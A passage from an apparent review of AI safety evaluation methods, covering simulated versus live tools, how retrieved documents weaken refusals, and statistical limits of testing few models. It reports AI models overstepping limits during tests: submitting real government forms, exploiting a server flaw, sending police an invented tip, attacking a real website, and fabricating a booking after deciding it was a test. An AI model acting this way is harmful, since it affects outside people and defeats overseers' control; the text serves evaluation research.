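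*Mind the GAP* avoids this confound because it has no chat condition, but it offers some evidence about the effect of wording. Half of its prompts named the tool and half described only the goal. Under the neutral system prompt, the difference was significant for only one of the six models, GPT-5.2, which was about 10 points less safe when the prompt named the tool. Naming a tool is therefore unlikely to explain most of the unsafe calls in that study. It is unknown whether the same holds for the smaller models in *Behavior Beyond Text*.

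The near-zero average effect of ReAct in Gringras's study is weak evidence that tools make little difference to safety. The scaffold's calculator, scratchpad and prompt search could not open a private file, contact anyone or change anything outside the test, so no call could be unsafe in itself. The benchmarks also scored only the final answer.

The models also used these tools in only about a quarter of the runs. If using a tool had lowered safety by 4 points in those runs, the average across all runs would have fallen by 1 point, which is within the study's 2-point equivalence margin. Gringras describes this version of ReAct as closer to a prompt for step-by-step reasoning than to a production agent, and warns that the result may not hold for agents with external tools.

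### Simulated and real tools

A simulated tool can return a fixed answer, as in *Mind the GAP*, or one that another language model makes up. More realistic tests run actual software on copied or invented data, in a sandbox isolated from the outside world. The most realistic tests connect the model to live services. *OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 earlier works on safety evaluation and found that only nine used real tools.

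One sandboxed benchmark gives an agent a command line, a file system, a web browser and local copies of programs for sharing files, managing code and tracking tasks. Language models play colleagues and customers, some of whom try to manipulate the agent. Across 356 tasks and seven models, an LLM judge found unsafe behaviour in 49% (Claude Sonnet 4) to 73% (o3-mini) of the tasks in which the agent reached the risky step.

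Agents failed to log in, find a page or download a file in 35% to 49% of tasks, so they never reached the risk. Vijayvargiya and colleagues left those tasks out of the unsafe rates. o3-mini behaved unsafely in 73% of the tasks where it reached the risk, which is about 41% of all tasks. Both figures are useful, but the 73% is a better guide to what a more capable model might do if it no longer failed at those earlier steps.

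When the tools are real software, a program can also check what changed, such as whether a protected file still exists. On the same runs, this check ranked the seven models very differently from the judge. The judge rated o3-mini the least safe, with unsafe behaviour in 73% of tasks, but the program found unsafe results in only 32%, the lowest rate of the seven. GPT-5 had the highest rate on the program's check, at 52%. One likely reason is that the judge counts failed attempts at harm while the program counts only completed ones, so a less capable agent scores as safer on the program's check.

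The judge also missed some real damage. In 6% to 15% of tasks, it called a run safe although the program had found a harmful change, often one involving passwords or other credentials. For Claude Sonnet 4, both methods gave the same rate, 49%, but they disagreed about which tasks were unsafe.

There is less evidence on what changes when the tools are live. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, June 2026) reports a joint test by the Singaporean and Korean AI safety institutes. The institutes gave the same three unnamed models the same 12 office and customer tasks, which involved sensitive data but no attacker. Singapore used imitation or local tools, while Korea used local and live ones, including a real workspace on the messaging service Slack.

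For any model and set of tasks, the share of runs that met every safety criterion differed by at most 7.5 percentage points between the institutes, and neither institute's scores were consistently higher. With about 60 runs on each side, differences of that size could easily be due to chance. The institutes differed more clearly in how often their agents reached the risk. Up to 3% of the safety criteria in Singapore's runs, and 5% to 19% in Korea's, were untestable because the agent had not taken the step they concerned. Live tools may have made the tasks harder to complete, but the institutes also simulated users differently, and Singapore excluded 17 runs that hit a length limit.

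Baek and colleagues excluded untestable criteria from the safety scores, and identifying these criteria takes some judgement. In one run, an agent summarised a list of software issues using only their titles, so it never opened the text that contained the secrets. The LLM judge counted this as safe handling, but a human reviewer decided that the run had not tested whether the agent would protect the secrets.

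The realism of a test also affects whether a model behaves as it would in use. On a flight-booking task, one agent had trouble with a payment card, concluded that the website was a demonstration and looked for a test payment button. Another could not open the booking site, decided that it was in a test and invented a reservation to put in the calendar. Agents rarely remarked that the situation wasn't real, and they did so only in this task. Still, when a run like these ends harmlessly, a tester can't tell whether the agent would have acted the same way with a real customer's card.

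### When a test reaches the outside world

Live tools remove some of these doubts, but failures during the test can then affect people outside it. According to Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Claude models took several kinds of unintended action on real websites, some run by American government agencies. The models submitted sensitive forms, ran commands on a server through a software flaw, and accessed data that required a fee or access token. Anthropic judged the impact to be minimal.

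Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* summarises some details that show how ordinary the causes can be. An unreleased model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident. Claude Haiku 4.5 had been told to stop before the final step but submitted forms because it expected one more confirmation page. On another task, it sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about a homicide. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic discovered it more than two months later.

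An error in the test environment can do more damage when a model can use tools. In cybersecurity evaluations that Anthropic reported in 2026, a model attacked a real company's website in four runs. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* quotes Anthropic's explanation that it had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. Anthropic had also run these models without the safeguards it adds to released products. The attacks are therefore poor evidence of what Claude would do to a website it believed to be real, although they still affected the company that owned the website.

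After the October findings, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic restricts Claude AI internet access after bypassing safeguards* reports that the suspension will last until the company can show that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable, and that the company has dropped some public evaluations or moved them offline. Anthropic also tested new blocking tools against the reported cases, and the tools blocked every one. This result is encouraging but limited evidence, because the company already knew about those cases when it ran the test.

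Moving a test offline makes it somewhat less realistic, but a tester can keep much of the realism by running real software on local data and checking each call before it takes effect. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that does this kind of check. If a call is an attempt to escape the test environment, the classifier blocks it before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. For tests that use web forms, a simpler precaution is to block access to the real website, so that the model gets an error message if the practice copy fails to load.

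## What changes when a model reads retrieved documents

Many products retrieve documents before the model answers. A company's chatbot might search the staff handbook, and a search assistant might read web pages. Retrieval changes only what the model reads, unlike a tool that sends an email or moves money. None of Gringras's scaffolds fetched outside documents, so the evidence on retrieval comes from other studies.

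Developers call the method retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, and use it mainly to make answers more accurate and up to date. Researchers have mostly found that even trusted documents make a model less safe, but they disagree about the cause.

### From a question to an answer

Suppose someone asks a library's chatbot, "Can I renew a book that another reader has reserved?" A simple system handles the question in four steps:

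1. In advance, the developer splits the library's documents into passages.
2. A search program, the retriever, scores each passage against the question. One common method, BM25, favours passages that share rare words with it, such as "renew" and "reserved".
3. The software puts the highest-scoring passages into a prompt, together with the question and an instruction such as "use only these documents".
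4. The model writes an answer.

An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, write the response as:

*r* = *G*(*i* ⊕ *D*ₖ ⊕ *q*)

With retrieval, the model receives a single prompt containing an instruction, the *k* best-matching documents and the question. Without retrieval, the prompt contains only the question and a different instruction. Turning on retrieval therefore changes at least two things, the documents and the instruction.

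If a model refuses a harmful question without documents and answers it with them, there are four plausible causes, which can also act together:

| Possible cause | Comparison that would test it |
|---|---|
| The documents contain the harmful answer | Documents with the answer against on-topic documents without it |
| The documents are on the harmful topic | On-topic documents against unrelated ones of the same length |
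| The input is longer | Unrelated documents against no documents |
| The model decides for itself to search | The same documents, found by the model or supplied by the tester |

### Eleven models with and without Wikipedia

In April 2025, An and colleagues put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, first without documents and then with the five best-matching paragraphs from English Wikipedia. A safety classifier, Llama Guard 2, labelled the responses. Eight of the models gave unsafe responses markedly more often with documents. For Llama-3-8B, the share of unsafe responses rose from 0.3% to 9.2%.

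Harmful documents explain only a small part of this. Using two language models and a manual check, An and colleagues found that 94.7% of the retrieved sets of paragraphs contained no harmful answer to the question. The table shows the share of unsafe responses for seven of the models:

| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Documents with a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
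| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Zephyr | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% |

For Llama-3-8B, the overall rate is 0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5%, or about 9.2%. Safe documents account for 7.5 points of that and harmful ones for 1.7, so removing the harmful documents would have eliminated only a small part of the problem. The gap between the last two columns is harder to interpret because they cover different questions. Most of the harmful documents concerned malware, and the models may answer malware questions more readily regardless of which documents they read.

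An and colleagues also read some cases where safe documents led to unsafe responses. Llama-3-8B refused a request about evading the police when it had no documents, but wrote a guide when given five harmless paragraphs, some about car chases. Most of it came from the model's own knowledge, although the prompt told it to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that the model treats the task as summarising sources, which its safety training did not cover.

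Retrieval also changed which kinds of question drew unsafe responses. Without documents, Llama-3-8B gave unsafe responses in 7 of 16 harm categories, most often on legal advice, malware and financial advice. With documents, it gave them in all 16, including misinformation and political campaigning. The category count somewhat exaggerates the change, because only about 17 of the 5,592 responses without documents (0.3%) were unsafe, too few to show up in every category, but the rate did rise in all 16. The increases followed different patterns in models that had read the same documents, so the pattern depends on the model as well as the collection.

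### The same questions with four sets of documents

Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, left out the retriever and chose the documents themselves. They gave five open models 346 harmful questions in four conditions: with no documents, with a Wikipedia article that contained at least part of the answer, with related articles that did not, and with random articles on safe topics. The table shows how often the models gave the specific harmful information in a reference answer:

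| Model | No documents | Answer present | On-topic | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Every model gave far more correct answers to harmful questions when the retrieved text contained the answer. The length of the text can't explain this, because the condition with the answer used one article, while the on-topic condition nearly always used three.

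These figures measure accuracy, not harmfulness. To measure harmfulness, Indira Saravanan and Fraser had three safety classifiers label each response and used the majority label. Some responses gave the correct information with a note that it was for educational purposes, and the classifiers labeled them safe. An inaccurate response can also be harmful if it gives dangerous advice that differs from the reference answer.

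Qwen's results show why a tester needs to measure both accuracy and harmfulness. On-topic documents raised its accuracy only from 15.9% to 17.3%, but clearly raised its rate of harmful responses. In one case, it wrote that the documents lacked the information and then gave instructions from its own knowledge. On-topic documents raised judged harmfulness slightly for Phi and left it about the same or lower for the other three models.

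The harmfulness labels are fairly rough. The three classifiers agreed only moderately. ShieldGemma flagged 0.2% of the responses about fraud, while the other two flagged about 15% and 16%. By majority vote, though, every model was most harmful with the answer present and least harmful with random documents.

### Unwilling or unable

A model can decline a harmful request on safety grounds or because it can't find an answer. Without documents, Phi refused a question about a violent crime on safety grounds. When given random articles about gardening, it replied that the documents didn't mention the subject. Both replies are safe, but the second gives no reason to expect that Phi would still refuse if the documents contained the answer.

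A language model sorted the refusals in *RAG-Safety-Bench* into these two types, and its labels matched human labels about 85% of the time. Refusals for lack of information generally became more common with on-topic documents and even more common with random ones.

The prompts encouraged this by telling the model to use only its own knowledge when it had no documents, and only the documents when it had them. A model that followed the second instruction could not answer most questions from three articles about gardening, whether or not the questions were harmful. In An and colleagues' test of harmless questions, Llama-3-8B answered 65.2% correctly with relevant paragraphs and 0.3% with random ones. The very low scores for random documents in *RAG-Safety-Bench* are therefore weak evidence that irrelevant text makes a model more careful.

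A model can also look safe overall because it lacks ability. In An and colleagues' main test, Gemma-7B gave unsafe responses about 3% of the time with or without documents. But it also refused 22.2% of harmless questions whose answers were in the paragraphs, while no other model refused more than 4.7%, so its low rate of unsafe responses was partly due to poor reading.

However, models that read better do not always give more harmful answers. Indira Saravanan and Fraser found that models that did better on harmless questions tended to give fewer harmful answers (a correlation of −0.70), the opposite of what they expected. Five models are too few to establish a trend. But all five answered at least 82% of the harmless questions correctly when the answer was present, so poor reading can't explain their refusals in that condition.

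### Does the content of the documents matter?

In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) let five models search Wikipedia or the web. With Wikipedia, the models' refusal rates on the unsafe XSTest prompts fell from 95–98% to 68–86%. The researchers concluded that the loss of safety is largely independent of the retrieved content.

To look for the cause, the researchers varied the document search used with one small model, Llama-3.2-3B. A single document lowered its refusal rate noticeably. Four rounds of searching with up to ten documents each lowered it only slightly further. A better search method found 50% of the relevant documents on a fact-checking test, up from 17%, and did not make the model less safe.

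Random articles did the least damage in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, whereas they should do about as much as relevant ones if content hardly matters. This conflicts less than it seems to with the result from Yu and colleagues, because they never tested random documents. All their searches aimed at the user's request, so even the weaker ones probably returned pages on the topic. Their result is good evidence that the amount of retrieved text matters little beyond the first document, at least for this model, but the topic could still matter a great deal.

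Their comparison also changed the instructions along with the documents. The agents ran in software that told them to search and summarise, while the direct calls did not include this. Yu and colleagues suggest that these instructions may lead a model to complete the task without judging whether it should. Extra safety instructions raised Llama's refusal rate with Wikipedia from 86% to 97%, almost its level without retrieval, but did not help GPT-4o-mini.

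Yu and colleagues' results on bias are harder to interpret. No web page describes the invented people in BBQ's passages, so the researchers removed the passages and asked general questions, such as whether men or women are more likely to be secretaries. A model with web access could reasonably answer that with employment statistics, so a drop in refusals doesn't clearly mean the model is less safe.

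### The same page delivered in different ways

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, came closer to separating the possible causes. They collected web pages related to 320 harmful requests and tested eight open models. GPT-4o scored each response from 1 (full refusal) to 5 (full compliance):

| What the model received | Average score |
|---|---|
| No page | 1.80 |
| Related page pasted into the prompt | 2.47 |
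| Related page that the model opened with a tool | 2.66 |
| Unrelated page that the model opened with a tool | 1.72 |

Pasting a related page into the prompt accounted for most of the increase, raising the average by 0.67 points. Having the model open the page with a tool added another 0.19, but this further increase was statistically significant in only five of the eight models. Unrelated pages about other dangerous subjects, such as illegal drugs and hacking, did not raise the average.

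Pages could raise the average without containing the harmful answer. It rose to 2.25 with pages that argued against the request or gave safety warnings, and to 2.91 with pages that provided what the user wanted. In one example, a Qwen model wrote a threat after reading an emergency plan for responding to that type of threat.

This seems to contradict *RAG-Safety-Bench*, in which most models stayed about as safe when given on-topic documents that didn't contain the answer. The choice of models explains much of the difference. Nawal and colleagues tested eight models, four of them from the Qwen2.5 family. Pages opposing the request raised the Qwen2.5 models' scores by an average of 0.70 points, compared with 0.20 for the other four. On-topic documents also affected Qwen more than any other model in *RAG-Safety-Bench*.

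Nawal and colleagues also tested the effect of length more carefully by measuring, for two Qwen models, the probability that a response would begin with a word typical of refusals. For Qwen2.5-7B, this was 83% with no page, 18% with a page opposing the request and 77% with an unrelated page of the same length. They used only requests for which the opposing page had already made responses more harmful, so the fall to 18% overstates the typical effect. The 77% may include some refusals for lack of information, because the list of words included "Unfortunately", which could begin "Unfortunately, the page doesn't say".

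Another of their conditions mostly avoids that problem. Six models opened the Wikipedia article on bicycles and then received a harmful request that did not mention the article. Nothing in the request limited them to the article, so they had little reason to claim that they lacked information. Their average score was 1.74, compared with 1.80 when they had no page. An extra article's worth of text therefore doesn't seem to weaken refusals by itself, although much longer inputs might.

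Most of the models in these studies are small and open, which limits how far the results generalise. Indira Saravanan and Fraser avoided commercial models because their questions would have broken the providers' terms of service. Existing comparisons suggest the effect is often smaller in stronger models. Pages opposing the request raised scores by 0.07 points for o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but by 0.61 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. When Yu and colleagues gave Gemma models access to Wikipedia, refusals of unsafe XSTest prompts fell by 31 points for the 1-billion-parameter model and by 6 points for the 27-billion-parameter model.

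### When the model decides to search

In their main experiment, Nawal and colleagues gave the model the page's address in the prompt and asked it to open the page. The results for the tool therefore don't show what happens when a model searches without being asked to.

The timing of the fetch seems to matter. In one variant, the model opened the page after a neutral request and received the harmful request in the next turn. The average score was 2.44, compared with 2.66 when both requests came in one message. Nawal and colleagues attribute the difference to a model becoming less likely to refuse once it has started acting on a harmful request. When they added only an extra turn containing a neutral greeting, the score fell by about a third as much.

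Nawal and colleagues also measured how often eleven models searched the web when the prompt told them to consult it about a harmful request but left them free not to. Qwen2.5-3B searched on 85% of the requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 27% and o4-mini on 1%. The researchers recorded only the decision to search and did not score the answers that followed.

The decision affects the overall result because the unsafe rate combines two groups of requests:

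unsafe rate = *p* × *u*ₛ + (1 − *p*) × *u*ₙ

A model's overall unsafe rate depends on how often it searches and on its unsafe rates with and without searching. Suppose two models both give unsafe answers 10% of the time after searching and 1% of the time otherwise. If one searches for 85% of harmful requests and the other for 27%, their overall unsafe rates are about 8.7% and 3.4%. A test that gave both models the documents automatically would not measure this difference.

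In *SafeSearch*, Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025) compared models without search with agents that could choose whether to search. The agents gave harmful answers up to twice as often, and up to three times as often after training that rewarded only correct answers. Harmful answers were more common when an agent searched, but this doesn't prove that searching caused them, because a model that is about to refuse has little reason to search.

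Systems that always retrieved documents, using the user's request as the search query, were usually more harmful than the agents. This suggests that the freedom to search is not the main danger. An agent can refuse a request before it reads any documents, whereas the model in a system that always retrieves receives documents with every request.

### Settings that a retrieval test must fix or vary

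The document collection should resemble the one the product uses. Wikipedia is a poor substitute for a hospital's records or the open web. The collection can also affect answers to harmless questions. *SafeSearch* (2025), a different paper with the same main title, reports that web search changed an agent's yes-or-no answers to 46 of 1,000 health questions, often towards accepting risky or unverified treatments. To find out why a score changes, a tester can pair each question with documents that contain the answer, on-topic documents that don't, and unrelated documents of the same length. The tester should also save copies of the documents, because web pages change.

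Retriever quality needs a separate check because a weak retriever can make a product look safe by missing dangerous passages. That protection may disappear when the developer improves the search. *RAG-Safety-Bench* supplies the documents directly, which shows how the model handles them but not how often the product would find them. A tester can run the product both with its own retriever and with documents supplied directly, and add harmless questions whose answers are in the collection. If the product can't answer the harmless questions, its refusals of harmful ones may only reflect poor search or poor reading.

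The tester should keep the instruction to rely on the documents the same across document conditions, or vary it separately. An and colleagues found nearly the same unsafe rates whether they told the models to use only the documents or also their own knowledge, but their documents came from a search on the question. With unrelated documents, the instruction could determine the result, because a model that follows an instruction to use only the documents would have no material for an answer.

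If the product's model chooses when to search, it should have the same choice in the test. The tester can then report how often the model searched and its unsafe rate with and without a search. Rerunning the test with the same documents already in the prompt would help show how much of the risk comes from the documents and how much from the way the model obtained them.

Attack prompts may not carry over between configurations either. An and colleagues optimised jailbreak prompts against Llama-3-8B without documents, and most of them failed when documents were added. A tester who reuses attacks developed against the model alone could therefore underestimate the risk in a product with retrieval.

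Output filters can greatly reduce the effect of retrieval on harmful responses. Without a filter, Nawal and colleagues counted 46.4% of responses as harmful when the model opened a related page and 24.6% when it had no page. With a filter, the figures were 5.1% and 3.6%. But the filter's false-positive rate rose from 7% to 9% without the page to 21% to 25% with it, so a test of a filtered product should also include harmless requests.

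## What a few model families can and cannot show

Gringras tested six models, and most studies of tools and retrieval tested between five and eleven. The claim that map-reduce makes language models less safe covers models that nobody has tested, so it needs much stronger evidence than the claim that map-reduce lowered the average score of Gringras's six models.

### Versions, families and providers

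A model version, such as Claude Opus 4.6, is one fixed set of trained weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds. A model family, such as Claude, is a group of versions from one developer that share training data, methods or ancestry. A provider is the company that runs a model and returns its answers, which is often but not always the developer. Gringras, for example, used Meta's Llama 4 Maverick through Together AI, which runs other companies' models.

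Some model names don't identify a version. Gringras requested Mistral's model as "mistral-large-latest" and DeepSeek's as "deepseek-chat". Names like these can later point to a newer version, so a tester who repeats the study with them may get different models.

Gringras tested one version from each of six families. The results are weak evidence about any of the families, because versions within a family can differ a lot. On Srinivasan and colleagues' sepsis task, teams of agents did 59 points worse than a single agent with one Claude model and 1 point worse with another.

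### Two intervals for the same effect

The table shows how many points each scaffold added to or removed from each model's score. Gemini's figures cover three benchmarks because it has no valid sycophancy results.

| Model | Direct calls | ReAct | Multi-agent critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
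| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |

Gringras reports an overall loss of 7.3 points under map-reduce, with a 95% interval from 6.4 to 8.1. Gringras calculated the interval by resampling the study's 2,617 items with replacement 2,000 times, using the same six models each time. The interval therefore measures how much the result might change with other items of the same kind, but not with other models.

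A rough interval for models in general can be calculated by treating the six changes as a sample and taking the mean plus or minus *t* × *s*/√*n*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the changes, *n* is the number of models and *t* is 2.57 for six values. The mean is −7.0 and *s* is 7.2, so the interval runs from about −14.6 to +0.6. Gringras does not report this interval, which is calculated here from the published changes. It includes zero and is about nine times as wide as the published one.

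The wider interval is only a rough guide because Gringras chose leading models from different developers for variety, rather than drawing the six at random. Gemini's change is also not quite comparable with the others because it is missing a benchmark. Without Gemini, the mean is −8.5 and the interval runs from about −17.1 to 0.0. The range for a single new model, estimated from the six changes, is wider still, from a loss of 27 points to a gain of 13.

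The same calculation weakens the reassuring results for the other two scaffolds. When the models are treated as a sample, the intervals run from about −2.9 to +1.4 for ReAct and from −3.9 to +2.3 for the critic, so both extend beyond the 2-point equivalence margin. Gringras showed that these scaffolds make little difference on average for the six models tested, but GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large 2 each lost an estimated 3.9 points with the critic, which is outside the margin.

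*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) re-analyses an experiment on six models by treating them as a sample, and warns that six are too few to estimate the variation between models precisely. The re-analysis allows the models to have different average scores but assumes that the experimental condition affects them all equally, which would clearly be wrong for map-reduce. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises researchers with fewer than about five independent models to describe those models and not generalise beyond them. Six models are just above that threshold if they count as independent.

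Results from a few models can still disprove a general claim. For example, Opus 4.6's loss of 15.5 points is enough to refute the claim that scaffolds never affect safety scores.

### Opposite effects on sycophancy

The sycophancy test gives the clearest example of an average that describes hardly any of the models. Map-reduce raised the overall share of answers that resist the user's opinion by 0.4 points, from 33.8% to 34.2%. The individual models moved much further:

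| Model | Direct calls | Map-reduce | Change | Items whose sub-questions mention the user's views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 | 50.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 | 58.0% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 | 29.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 | 26.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 | 25.8% |

Random variation in which items were chosen can't explain the two largest changes. Each model answered 500 items per configuration, so even if the answers with and without the scaffold were unrelated, the 95% intervals would be about −23 to −11 points for Opus 4.6 and +14 to +24 points for Llama 4. Opus 4.6 also went from leading GPT-5.2 by 6.5 points under direct calls to trailing it by 13.6 under map-reduce.

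Gringras looked for an explanation in how each model splits up a question. In the invented item about banning cars, a model might write a neutral sub-question about the effects of a ban, or one about why a cyclist like Dana would support it. The second would carry Dana's opinion into the next step. A program searched the sub-questions for the user's political leaning, values or stated opinions. When Opus 4.6's sub-questions mentioned them, its final answer resisted the user's opinion 18.7% of the time, compared with 46.0% when they did not.

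Across the five models, those that mentioned the user's views more often tended to become more sycophantic under map-reduce, with a rank correlation of 0.9. Gringras gives a *p*-value of 0.037, using an approximation meant for larger samples. Five models can be ranked in only 120 orders, and 10 of those would give a correlation at least this strong in either direction, so the exact *p*-value is 0.083. The explanation is plausible, but five models can't establish it. The items may also differ, since a model is more likely to mention politics when the question is strongly political.

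### Would a combined score rank models reliably?

A buyer might want one safety score per model, averaged over several benchmarks and scaffolds. Such a score is useful only if other reasonable benchmarks and scaffolds would rank the models in much the same way. Generalizability theory is a statistical method for checking this. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) explains that the method divides measurement error into separate sources, such as raters, test items and the occasion.

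In a school exam, the method estimates how much of the spread in marks reflects lasting differences between students and how much depends on which questions and examiners they happened to get. Gringras puts the models in the place of the students, and the benchmarks and scaffolds in the place of the questions and examiners. For four scaffolds and four benchmarks, the generalizability coefficient is:

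*G* = *M* / (*M* + *S*/4 + *B*/4 + *R*/16)

*M* is the variance of the models' lasting average scores. *S* measures how much the models' relative positions shift between scaffolds, and *B* measures how much they shift between benchmarks. *R* covers shifts specific to one combination of scaffold and benchmark, plus chance variation. A coefficient of 1 means the combined score reflects only lasting differences between models, and 0 means it reflects none.

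In the October revision, Gringras puts the reliability coefficient, *G*, at 0.251. The estimate of *M*, the variance between models, is 0.00069, a standard deviation of about 2.6 percentage points. These values imply that the three error terms have a combined standard deviation of about 4.5 points, which is larger than the differences between models that the score is meant to measure. The largest source of error is *B*, because models that do well on one benchmark often do worse on another.

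A decision study uses the estimated variances to predict how precise a different design would be. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends doing one after a small pilot. More tests would help, but even with 8 scaffolds and 12 benchmarks, six times as many combinations, Gringras projects that only about half of the variance in the combined score (0.51) would reflect lasting differences between models.

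All of these figures are very uncertain. The 95% interval for the coefficient of 0.251 runs from 0.000 to 0.879, a range that includes both useless and very good. Leaving out the sycophancy test gives 0.58, and a method that can include Gemini gives 0.37, both with intervals almost as wide. The main reason is the small number of models. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that a study can estimate error from tens of thousands of responses, but its estimate of the variance between systems has only as many degrees of freedom as the number of systems minus one. With five values from a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the distribution's variance runs from about 0.36 to 8.3 times the estimate. Adding benchmarks reduces the error in each model's score, but a precise estimate of *M* requires more models.

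Gringras concludes that a combined score is not a sound basis for deciding whether to deploy a model. The wide interval supports that conclusion but does not show that combined scores are worthless.

The shares of variation that Gringras attributes to benchmark (15.1%) and scaffold (0.5%) are also inconclusive. The benchmark share is large mainly because average scores differ widely between tests, from 33.8% on sycophancy to 90.8% on BBQ under direct calls, and that difference doesn't help anyone choose between models. Model accounts for 1.5% of the variation and the interaction between model and benchmark for another 1.9%, while 77.6% is unexplained.

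The scaffold explains a tiny share of the variance, even though that share includes map-reduce's loss. Each result is either safe or unsafe, so individual results vary widely, and a 7-point loss in one of four configurations accounts for little of that variation. Share of variance is therefore a poor guide to whether an effect matters in practice.

### Why models are not independent

Language models have much in common, although statistical formulas usually assume that each model provides separate evidence. Developers train models on overlapping parts of the public internet and tune them with similar methods. Some models learn from the outputs of a stronger model (distillation), and others share a base model.

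Related models can share specific mistakes. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested whether coding models recommend software packages that don't exist, which an attacker could then create and fill with malicious code. When Llama-3.1-8B failed, the request went to the larger Llama-3.3-70B, which corrected only 14 of 85 failures. The two models often invented the same names, such as "fastyaml" and "pdfgenius". *Names Can Hurt* recommends using a second model from another family but did not test whether that would work better.

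Models from different developers can also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, pairs from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues found no publicly stated connection between them.

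Some of this agreement arises simply because many models, like many people, choose the same tempting wrong answer. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) adjusted for how strongly each question's wrong answers attracted the other models in the study, and still found above-chance agreement on errors across 38 models and ten benchmarks. This adjusted agreement averaged 0.17 for the pairs of models whose free-text writing was most alike in structure and 0.09 for the least alike pairs, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. Tieman and Markou resampled whole models to calculate their main intervals, which is the right approach for a claim about models in general.

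*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about future events. Shared training may contribute to these correlations, but an unexpected event would make any sensible forecasters wrong in the same direction.

By a standard formula, *k* models with an average error correlation of *r* provide as much evidence as *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to nine LLM judges from seven families, including Llama 4 Maverick. Their average correlation was 0.39, which made them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten judges are equivalent to 3.5 independent ones and finds that family alone doesn't explain the shared errors.

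If scaffold effects were as correlated as the errors in Kohli's panel, six models would provide about as much evidence as two. But Kohli's correlations are for mistakes on individual questions, and models that make similar mistakes may still react differently to a scaffold. Gringras's six models reacted differently, with changes under map-reduce ranging from −15.5 to +0.9. Correlation between models also matters more for some claims than for others. Behavior that all current models share does little harm to a conclusion about current models, but it could make the conclusion wrong for models trained differently.

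### One family in several roles

The same family can also help to produce the test on which its models receive a score. In Gringras's study, three families had more than one role:

| Role | Claude | Gemini | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the test | Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
| Writer of items | An earlier Claude model (sycophancy) | None | None |
| Builder of the software | Opus 4.6, the main builder | Some stages | Some stages |
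| Judge or checker | Opus 4.6, second judge | Gemini 3 Flash, main judge | GPT-5.2, re-scored 200 responses |

Each role could affect the scores differently. A Claude model might find questions written by another Claude model unusually easy or hard. A judge might make the same mistakes as the model it grades. Kim and colleagues found that model judges accepted wrong answers that matched their own, so they overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same developer.

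The builder's influence is harder to detect. Building test software involves many small decisions about how to word prompts, when to retry failed calls and how to extract answers. Someone who builds the software with Opus 4.6 may keep adjusting these until they suit the way Opus 4.6 responds. Such decisions can greatly change one model's score while barely affecting the others. For example, the rule about taking the last answer letter substantially raised only Llama 4's BBQ score.

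Asking a model to check its own software is a weak safeguard. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that when similar models build, defend and test a program, the tester tends to miss the flaws the builder introduced because both have the same blind spots.

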